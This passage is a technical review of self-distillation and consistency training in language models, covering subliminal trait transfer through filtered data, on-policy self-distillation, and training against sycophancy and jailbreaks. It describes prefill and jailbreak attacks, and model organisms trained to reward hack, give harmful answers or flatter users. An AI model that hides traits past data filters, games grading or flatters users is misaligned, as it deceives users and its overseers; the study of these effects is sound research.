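Correct labels recovered much of the lost accuracy. One remedy gave the teacher less weight on classes where it did badly on held-out labelled images. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy to 4.2% on the ten worst classes and 48.6% on average, both higher than with ordinary training. The remedy can't be used when a model's own outputs are the only targets. These experiments also predate today's language models, where the drops in accuracy may differ in size.

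### How a trait passes through unrelated outputs

Self-distillation can also change behaviour that the training data never mention. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A language model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any reference to the trait and fine-tune a student on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

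Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose training on the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Take any other output $h$, on any input, and let $J$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one gradient step of size $\eta$ moves its weights by

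$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input's topic. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step on the trait, the student's step also improves the trait unless $J\Delta$ is zero.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Let $a + b$ be the strength of the trait and $2a - b$ the unrelated output. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and trait training moves the teacher to (1, 1), which raises its trait strength from 0 to 2 and its unrelated output from 0 to 1. Gradient descent on the unrelated output alone takes the student to (0.4, −0.2), where it matches the teacher's output exactly and has a trait strength of 0.2, a tenth of the teacher's. A student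 that starts at (0, −3) ends at (−0.8, −2.6). It also matches the teacher's output, but its trait strength falls from −3 to −3.4.

The theorem covers a single small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested full training runs on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs. They trained a teacher to classify digits with the first ten. They then trained a student that started from the teacher's initial weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

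The two gradients barely overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the training loss curves looked the same as before. The loss therefore did not show whether a student could read digits.

The models may not need to share all their weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, concluded from similar experiments that the models must start from the same weights. But Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers, or even a different architecture, and it still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs. It did need the same output layers as the teacher, and its accuracy stayed at chance when the layer for the digit outputs was new and random.

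### How well the effect reproduces in language models

Results in language models vary widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can change. A preference for wolves appeared in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. At rank 32, deleting the system prompt used in training cut the figure to 13%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1, or when they trained all the weights.

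Later work makes "artifact" look too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also tested whether teacher and student have to share a start. They counted how often a student trained on number sequences showed a stronger preference than every control student, and how much its preference had risen in those cases:

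| What the Pythia models share | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer through numbers therefore does not require the teacher and student to start from the same weights, but it is far stronger when they do. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

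Tang and colleagues got a different result when they trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30, a different model was a better teacher than a version of the student's own model. The full probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text contains no animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced the transfer. With full probabilities, part of the trait is visible in the training target, and a shared starting point matters less.

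Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences for favourite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions also passed to students in 7 of 8 models, although the shift ranged from under 0.2 points to about 10. Filtering the data does not reliably prevent the transfer. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that the signal lies in a small set of tokens, but the best way to find them required versions of the teacher with different traits, which a developer who does not suspect the trait would not have.

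### Why a frozen copy meets the shared-start condition

A frozen copy of the model necessarily has the same weights the model starts training with. Many subliminal-learning experiments use such a copy as the teacher and add a sentence about the trait to its prompt.

A prompt changes no weights, so the theorem does not cover this case directly. But in two open models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*) found that the prompt acted much like a single vector added to the hidden states, and that fine-tuning taught the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. For four of the 16 animals they tested, the vector could not produce the preference directly, and none of those preferences transferred. They think transfer between models is weak because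 different models represent the same concept with different vectors.

Self-distillation with extra information in the prompt, such as an error message, has the same structure. The student learns from every effect the added text has on the copy's outputs, including effects the developers did not intend. None of these studies tested whether ordinary feedback transmits unwanted traits in this way, but starting from the same model as the copy does not protect the student from them.

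A copy with no added prompt or training has no new trait to transfer. Its outputs initially match the model's on every input, so $J\Delta$ is zero and training to match them produces no gradient.

Training a model to stay close to an unaltered copy of itself can also keep it from picking up a trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* added a KL penalty toward the starting model that was strongest early in training. Across five models trained on number sequences, the penalty reduced the average rise in the target preference from 3.0 points to 0.2. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, a similar penalty lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%, so the protection depends on the setting. The penalty also protects only against traits that the starting model lacks.

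## Self-distillation of language models that reason

*On-policy self-distillation* trains a model on answers it has just written, using a copy of the model as the teacher. The copy also receives the solution to the problem, since otherwise it would have nothing to teach. Researchers apply the method mainly to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In early experiments, it produced higher accuracy than reinforcement learning and little loss of earlier skills. Later experiments found that the gains often do not carry over to new problems, and that training on mathematics can remove a model's habit of doubting its own work. Most of this harm probably comes from imitating a teacher that has information the student lacks, and less from strengthening the model's own biases.

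### From an attempt to an update

In each training step, the student, which is the model in training, first writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$. The teacher, which is the same model or a copy of it, then rescores every token of the attempt with some extra information $c$ in its prompt, such as a reference solution. Finally, the optimiser moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the loss

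$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the teacher's weights, which the optimiser treats as constant. If the teacher and student have the same weights, only $c$ can make their probabilities differ.

Three versions appeared in January 2026. Hübotter and colleagues give the teacher error messages and successful attempts at the same problem. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher an expert's demonstration. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the teacher a reference solution and keeps it fixed at the initial model. Some versions reverse the KL divergence or use a symmetric form.

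Suppose a student has made an algebra mistake and assigns probabilities of 0.20 to "Wait" and 0.80 to "So" as its next token. A teacher that has the solution assigns them 0.01 and 0.99, because text that follows a known solution rarely stops to reconsider. This position adds 0.43 to the loss, and training pushes the probability of "Wait" down toward 1%. "Wait" might have led the student to find its mistake, but the loss depends only on the student's and teacher's probabilities, not on whether the attempt succeeds.

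In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that a Qwen3-1.7B student and a Qwen3-8B teacher gave to words such as "but" and "wait". In a geometry attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher, which had access to the answer, gave "But" about 1/7 of the student's probability and "wait" about 1/140. In an attempt that reached the right answer, it gave one instance of "but" about 1/330,000 of the student's probability. Without the answer, the same teacher tended to favour such words.

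Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review, describe a general reason for this, which they credit to Shen and colleagues. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{p(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

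A token therefore gains probability if it makes the solution $c$ easier to predict. Tokens from the next line of the solution do this, but "maybe" usually doesn't.

### Gains in accuracy and retention

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning from checked answers, and with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the informed teacher wrote. The last column shows the average result on four tests of other abilities.

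| Training | Programming score | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts, and the model lost slightly less of its other abilities than it did with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw only a successful attempt, self-distillation averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, with answers less than a third as long. Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% in chemistry with self-distillation, compared with at most 57.5% with GRPO, but GRPO did better in biology with both models tested.

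Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach Qwen2.5-7B facts about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. In another experiment, where a model learned three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at each skill once training on the next began.

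Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model learn from medical answers that didn't show their reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think's score rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation, but fell to 23.5% with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and its results depend on how well the model can use the extra information. A 3B model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14B model did seven points better.

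Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that students sometimes began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although only the teacher had received a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed these phrases. In mathematics, students also pick up more damaging habits that make sense only with the teacher's prompt.

### Suppressed doubt in mathematics

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured how putting a solution in the prompt changes a model's writing. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "hmm".

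| Extra information in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of the solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Next, they fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers written without help or 800 correct answers written with the full solution. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. All the training answers were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the drop. But the aided answers were also about six times shorter, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing expressions of doubt from the effect of removing other reasoning.

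On-policy self-distillation on about 14,000 mathematics problems was similarly harmful. When the teacher's prompt included full solutions, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, another competition. GRPO slightly improved accuracy on both. Self-distillation did less harm when the teacher's prompt included only the final write-up.

Kim and colleagues tested whether losing words of doubt causes the harm by penalising the ten words during GRPO, even in correct answers. The answers got shorter and accuracy fell, although by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much, because the list misses many ways of expressing doubt and includes words such as "check" that have other uses.

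The harm also depended on how varied the training problems were. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and answers became up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, the smallest training sets did the most harm, and even the full set left the model worse than before training.

A simple example shows how a model can do well on the problems it trains on and badly on others. Suppose half of all problems need method A and half need method B, and a student can tell which method a problem needs only by running a check. It runs the check 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it solves 80% of problems. A teacher with the solution gives the right method a probability of 0.98 and the check 0.02. On a new problem, the student can't tell which method the teacher would favour. If the loss is the KL divergence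 from the teacher to the student, the student minimises it by matching the teacher's average, which is 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for the check. It then solves only 51% of problems. If training repeats a few problems many times, the student can instead memorise which method each one needs, so it can drop the check and still solve them.

Robert and Qader point out that robotics researchers already knew this problem as the *imitation gap*. Copying a better-informed teacher works if the student can work out the missing information. A car with only a camera can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the scene, because the camera shows much of what is on the map.

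### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that memorisation could account for much of self-distillation's early success in programming. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, hiding only half of each problem's tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead held out half of the problems and trained three models on the rest, with four random seeds each.

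| Model | Self-distillation, training problems | Self-distillation, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The table shows changes in percentage points. The results for the training problems come only from the hidden tests, so the models had learned programs that worked, but only for those problems.

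In science and tool use, self-distillation and GRPO reached similar average accuracy in the subject they trained on, at 66.1% and 67.0%. But self-distillation on any of the four sciences lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. When the training subject was tool use, self-distillation slightly raised accuracy in the other subjects and GRPO slightly lowered it.

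Adhinarta and colleagues also questioned whether the extra information was responsible for the gains in mathematics. Qwen3 can reason at length before answering, which its developers call thinking, and this can be turned off. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* turns thinking on for the teacher and off for the student. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B scored 19.3% before training. After training, it scored 33.1% if the teacher's prompt had included the right solution, 33.2% if it had included the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% if it had included no solution. The student had mainly learned to think even with thinking turned off, which it could have learned from a teacher with no extra information.

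In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) avoided this confusion by giving the teacher and student the same thinking setting in most of their experiments. They tested models from 0.6B to 8B and found gains only in narrow conditions, mostly with short attempts, few training steps and certain models. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% after self-distillation.

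They also varied the teacher's extra information across five models, whose average accuracy before training was 49.6%:

| Extra information | Attempts up to 256 tokens | Attempts up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the teacher the correct solution helped slightly with short attempts, but with longer ones it did as much harm as giving it an unrelated solution. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher received correct answers and to 42.2% when it received wrong ones. Li and colleagues generally used a single random seed, so small differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that adding any text to the teacher's prompt can change what the student learns.

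The worst result came from a 4B model that Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned themselves. Self-distillation lowered its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0%, and only 3.4% of its answers still had the required format. Training the same model with GRPO instead gave 33.7%. But self-distillation can take very little compute. With the released Qwen3-1.7B, 50 training steps used 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0%, while GRPO used 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%.

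### Extra information, shared weights and on-policy training

Kaur and colleagues came closest to separating the possible causes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on and measured its average accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Teacher | Extra information | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference solution | 35.0% |
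| Copy of the student | Reference solution | 30.8% |

On-policy training alone doesn't seem to cause the harm, since the student improved when an 8B teacher scored its attempts without seeing a solution. GRPO is also on-policy, and in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments it mostly preserved or improved performance on new problems. The harm can also occur without on-policy training. A model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed answers written with access to the solution lost more than half its accuracy on AIME 2024.

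The student's accuracy was 4.2 points lower when the 8B teacher had the solution. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the extra information is the best-supported cause of the drop. The student also wrote "wait" less often, 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens compared with 3.79 when the teacher had no solution. Kaur and colleagues caution that they have not shown that using fewer such words lowers accuracy.

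The effect of shared weights is harder to isolate. Replacing the 8B teacher with a copy of the student lowered the score by another 4.2 points, but the copy was also a weaker model. Shared weights alone can't cause the drop, because an identical copy with no extra information produces no gradient.

Small models may even benefit from a teacher that shares their weights, according to Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. They sampled at least 45,000 continuations per question to estimate which next tokens most often led to a right answer, and compared the direction in which the teacher pushed the student with the direction that would most improve its chances of answering correctly. Larger teachers guided the 1.7B student better than an informed copy of itself did, but this was not true for the 0.6B student. They suggest that a student benefits only from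 reasoning it can follow.

Armandpour and colleagues also found that the teacher's push was usually more helpful when the student's attempt was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B on a reading test, the average cosine between this push and the ideal direction was 0.058 for wrong attempts and 0.001 for right ones. Training only on failed attempts might avoid some of the harm, though even 0.058 is a weak match.

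The amount of extra information given to the teacher also matters, but the studies disagree about how. Kaur and colleagues found that when the student could write long answers, giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution. Li and colleagues found that giving only the final answer was the worst choice. Both studies used Qwen3 and Olmo models, but their losses and attempt lengths differed, and neither tested which difference matters.

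### Fixed and moving teachers

A teacher that stays fixed at the initial model cannot benefit from what the student learns. A teacher that is always identical to the current student, apart from its prompt, can reinforce the student's mistakes. A common compromise is a moving average,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta + \alpha\,\theta$$

in which the teacher moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the student at every step.

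Hübotter and colleagues found that a teacher using the student's current weights reached 36.1% in programming, and training eventually broke down. A fixed teacher reached 48.8%, a moving average 49.3%, and a teacher held close to the initial one 50.6%. The difference between the fixed teacher and the moving average is within the margin of error.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where a moving-average teacher shortened the student's answers and lowered its accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. They describe a feedback loop in which the student becomes more confident, the teacher takes on that confidence, and the student then learns from a more confident teacher.

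How quickly the teacher is updated may explain part of the disagreement. Hübotter and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$, so the teacher's initial weights still made up half of the average after about 69 steps. Kim and colleagues used 0.05 and reached that point after about 14 steps. The programming experiment also repeated a small set of problems, and excess confidence does less harm in that setting. For varied problems, a fixed teacher seems safer. Robert and Qader note that no study has compared the ways of updating a teacher across several kinds of extra information.

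### When a model finds fewer ways to solve a problem

Robert and Qader use *collapse* to mean a gradual narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce. This can happen even as average accuracy rises. They cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model's next-token probabilities were more spread out than those of a model trained with GRPO, yet its solutions were less varied, so the spread of next-token probabilities is not a reliable measure of variety either.

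Collapse can also have causes other than an informed teacher. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the correct answers the model samples, which lowers the probability of rarer correct answers. Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can also make it lose rare patterns, much as weak patterns shrink in the theory of repeated self-distillation.

An informed teacher adds another cause when its extra information is one of the student's own successes. Suppose a student uses one correct method 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and both always work. The teacher sees a randomly chosen success, which multiplies its odds of using the method shown by 2.7. If the student fully minimises the loss above, its use of the common method rises to 88%. The method gains only because it was already common, which is entrenchment. With a fixed teacher, the share settles at about 90%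 over further rounds. If the teacher becomes a copy of the student after each round, the share rises to 94%, then 97%, and approaches 100%.

In this light, the source of the extra information matters. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations, and their model solved more problems than before training, even with up to 128 attempts at each. Hübotter and colleagues used the student's own successes. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated that method, the model wrote fewer distinct programs per problem than with GRPO. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

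Hübotter and colleagues tested this more directly. When they added the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt, the share of the teacher's programs that gave the same output as that attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%. Students of that teacher scored 44.5%, compared with 48.3% when the prompt left out the failed attempt, and their next-token probabilities became more concentrated.

Robert and Qader consider it settled that average accuracy can hide collapse, and that extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it. The second claim seems less certain after the later experiments, in which unrelated solutions and wrong answers sometimes worked as well as correct ones. They list the effect of self-distillation on earlier skills as disputed. Hübotter and colleagues found less forgetting than with GRPO after training on one task, but another study they cite found more forgetting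 when a model learned several tasks in sequence.

### Entrenchment or a mismatch in knowledge

The losses in mathematics look mainly like a mismatch. Training removed the student's useful habit of expressing doubt about its work because the teacher did not need it, whereas entrenchment would have strengthened an existing fault. If showing the teacher a solution lowers the student's score as much when the teacher is a copy of the student as when it is the 8B model, the solution accounts for 4.2 of the 6.4 points that Qwen3-1.7B lost, or about two thirds. The estimate is rough because the test had only 90 problems and the effect may depend on the teacher.

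The teacher and student differ in what they know, how they reason and what text they respond to. A thinking teacher can change a non-thinking student even when no solution is provided, and an unrelated solution also affects what the student learns. The experiments with full solutions measure the combined effect of these differences.

There is better evidence that entrenchment causes lost variety, especially when the teacher is given the student's own attempts or its weights are updated to match the student's too quickly. The form of the loss can add to it. Suppose the student gives a useful next step a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.5, and both give the remaining probability to a single alternative. With the loss above, the gradient on the useful step's score is only 0.007, because, as Armandpour and colleagues show, it is proportional to the student's probability for that step.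 With the KL divergence in the other direction, the gradient is 0.499.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses that other direction but caps each token's contribution to the loss, and Li and colleagues set the cap at 0.05. A contribution above the cap is constant, so it has no gradient. In this example, the cap removes the push toward the useful step and leaves a very small push away from it. The cap also blocks the strongest pushes against words of doubt, and would remove the push against "Wait" in the earlier example. This may be one reason Li and colleagues' models mostly wrote longer answers after training, while those of Kim and colleagues and of Kaur and colleagues wrote shorter ones.

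## Training activations to agree across prompts

*Activation consistency training* takes its target from a prompt with something removed, whereas the teacher's prompt in the mathematics experiments contained a solution that the student's prompt lacked. If a user writes "I like answer A" before a multiple-choice question, a language model will often pick A even when A is wrong, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. The same model may answer correctly without the remark. Developers can then use its hidden states on the plain question as the target, without having to write a correct answer.

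The method reduces sycophancy in models that already handle the plain question well. But *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) trained models to be sycophantic and then applied the method, which usually made the sycophancy worse.

### The activation loss and the output loss

Irpan and colleagues call the plain question the clean prompt and the version with the misleading cue the wrapped prompt. They first tested the idea without any training, by overwriting Gemma 2 2B's hidden states as it processed a wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

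Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce those states by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{clean}})\big) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ is the model's initial weights, and sg is a stop-gradient. The average runs over all layers and all matching tokens. A penalty on representation drift has almost the same form, but it compares two models on the same input.

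Training on every token position proved unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest ending that the two prompts share. In the example, this is the question and its answer options. The hidden states there still differ between the prompts because each position also draws on the text before it, including the user's remark. The loss therefore trains the model to process the question as if the remark were absent. If the cue comes after the question, the shared ending may shrink to the few tokens that close the prompt.

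The output-level counterpart is *bias-augmented consistency training*, called output consistency training below. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, using a cross-entropy loss that has no term for hidden states.

### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

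| Model | Before training | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods did about equally well, and neither changed accuracy on the plain questions by more than 2.5 points.

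They differed much more on *jailbreaks*, prompts that use role-play or added text to get an answer to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The training data contained only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when wrapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average results were:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
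| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Models trained for output consistency blocked far more jailbreaks than models trained with the activation loss, but they also refused more harmless requests. The difference in refusals is less certain, because the test had only 191 benign requests, all chosen to look harmful. Some other settings for output consistency gave smaller safety gains with fewer refusals. The activation loss worked much better on some models than on others. On one set of jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, with no loss on benign requests, but only from 88.8% to 72.4% for Gemma 3 4B.

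In a follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference on sycophancy. They trained five open models and measured how much a user's suggestion raised the chance of the model giving the suggested answer. On average, activation consistency reduced this effect to 4% of its original size, and output consistency to 78%. Activation consistency reduced sycophancy much less on a different test, in which users describe themselves and ask for opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. Agreement with the user fell only from 90% to 80%, while a model with no sycophancy would score 50%.

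### Activation distance is a poor measure of behaviour

Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Neither of the two methods lowered the other's loss much, which suggests that they work differently. Output consistency improved the model from 62.1% to 74.0% but pushed the activations on the clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Activation consistency kept those activations close together and reached 73.3%, but hardly lowered the cross-entropy.

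For example, suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers, and the model answers correctly whenever the first is positive. Its state is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the wrapped prompt, so the wrapped answer is wrong and the squared distance between the states is 4. Output training might move the wrapped state to (1, 3), which corrects the answer but increases the squared distance to 9. Conversely, the states (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) give different answers even though the squared distance between them is only 0.04.

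Experiments with jailbreaks support the same conclusion. Gautam and colleagues put harmful requests into several jailbreak wrappers and measured how much each wrapper changed the vectors inside the attention layers of three models. The changes were about the same size whether the model complied or refused. They also sampled 100 replies to a single jailbreak prompt. For two of the three models, a probe on hidden states from early in the reply could predict quite well whether the model would comply. These hidden states therefore encode the outcome, but a distance over all directions also includes many changes unrelated to it.

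A small activation distance is thus neither necessary for good behaviour nor enough to ensure it. Even a distance of zero over the shared ending would guarantee a match only for the first token of the reply, because later tokens can still depend on the cue. Developers who use the activation loss should judge the result by what the model writes.

### Attacks that leave the compared activations unchanged

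In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how", and lets the model continue. The added text comes after the prompt and can't affect the prompt's hidden states, so the activation loss is zero however the model responds. The injectivity theorem does not help, because the loss is computed only at positions where the two texts are still identical.

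Gautam and colleagues measured how many percentage points such attacks added to the rate of compliance with harmful requests:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| Activation consistency | 50 | 80 |
| Output consistency | 0 | 0 |

A loss of zero can't explain the increase for Gemma, so something else in the training or testing must have caused it. The output loss worked because it applies to the reply, where the attack has its effect.

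In another experiment, the activation loss fell normally during training but the behaviour did not improve. Gemma models tend to produce distressed-sounding text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns and had another model rate the replies. On everyday requests, 62.4% of the final replies were rated highly distressed before training, 89.6% after activation consistency training and none after output consistency training. The clean prompt contained only the original request, so most of the conversation had nothing to be matched against. Gautam and colleagues argue that many sets of hidden states could therefore satisfy the loss without producing calm replies. But ordinary instruction tuning also raised the rate, to 78.4%, so the activation loss may not explain the whole increase.

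### Training on models that already have a fault

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can also make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani tested this more directly than anyone else discussed here. From seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they made 108 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs and compared how often the fault appeared before and after.

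They induced four faults:

- **Reward hacking.** The model games the grading of a task, for example by writing code that only handles the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

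Activation consistency and output consistency were two of the seven methods. In the other five, the model writes answers to new prompts, a procedure selects, revises or scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the results. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own greedy answers, made by always taking the most probable next token, with no selection. The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

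| Fault | Rate before | Activation consistency | Output consistency | Other five methods | Greedy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

Activation consistency lowered reward hacking in all 20 runs but lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20. The sycophancy result is clear evidence of entrenchment, although the experiments did not measure whether sycophancy became harder to remove. The rise in spurious correlation is less certain, because it fell in 6 of the 20 runs. Output consistency lowered sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, which could be due to chance.

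The large falls in reward hacking may have happened simply because the models lost the ability to game tests. According to an appendix, models averaged only 0.28 on MMLU after activation consistency and 0.26 after output consistency, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, compared with about 0.52 after the other methods. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse, so Africa and Mani's training setup may be the cause.

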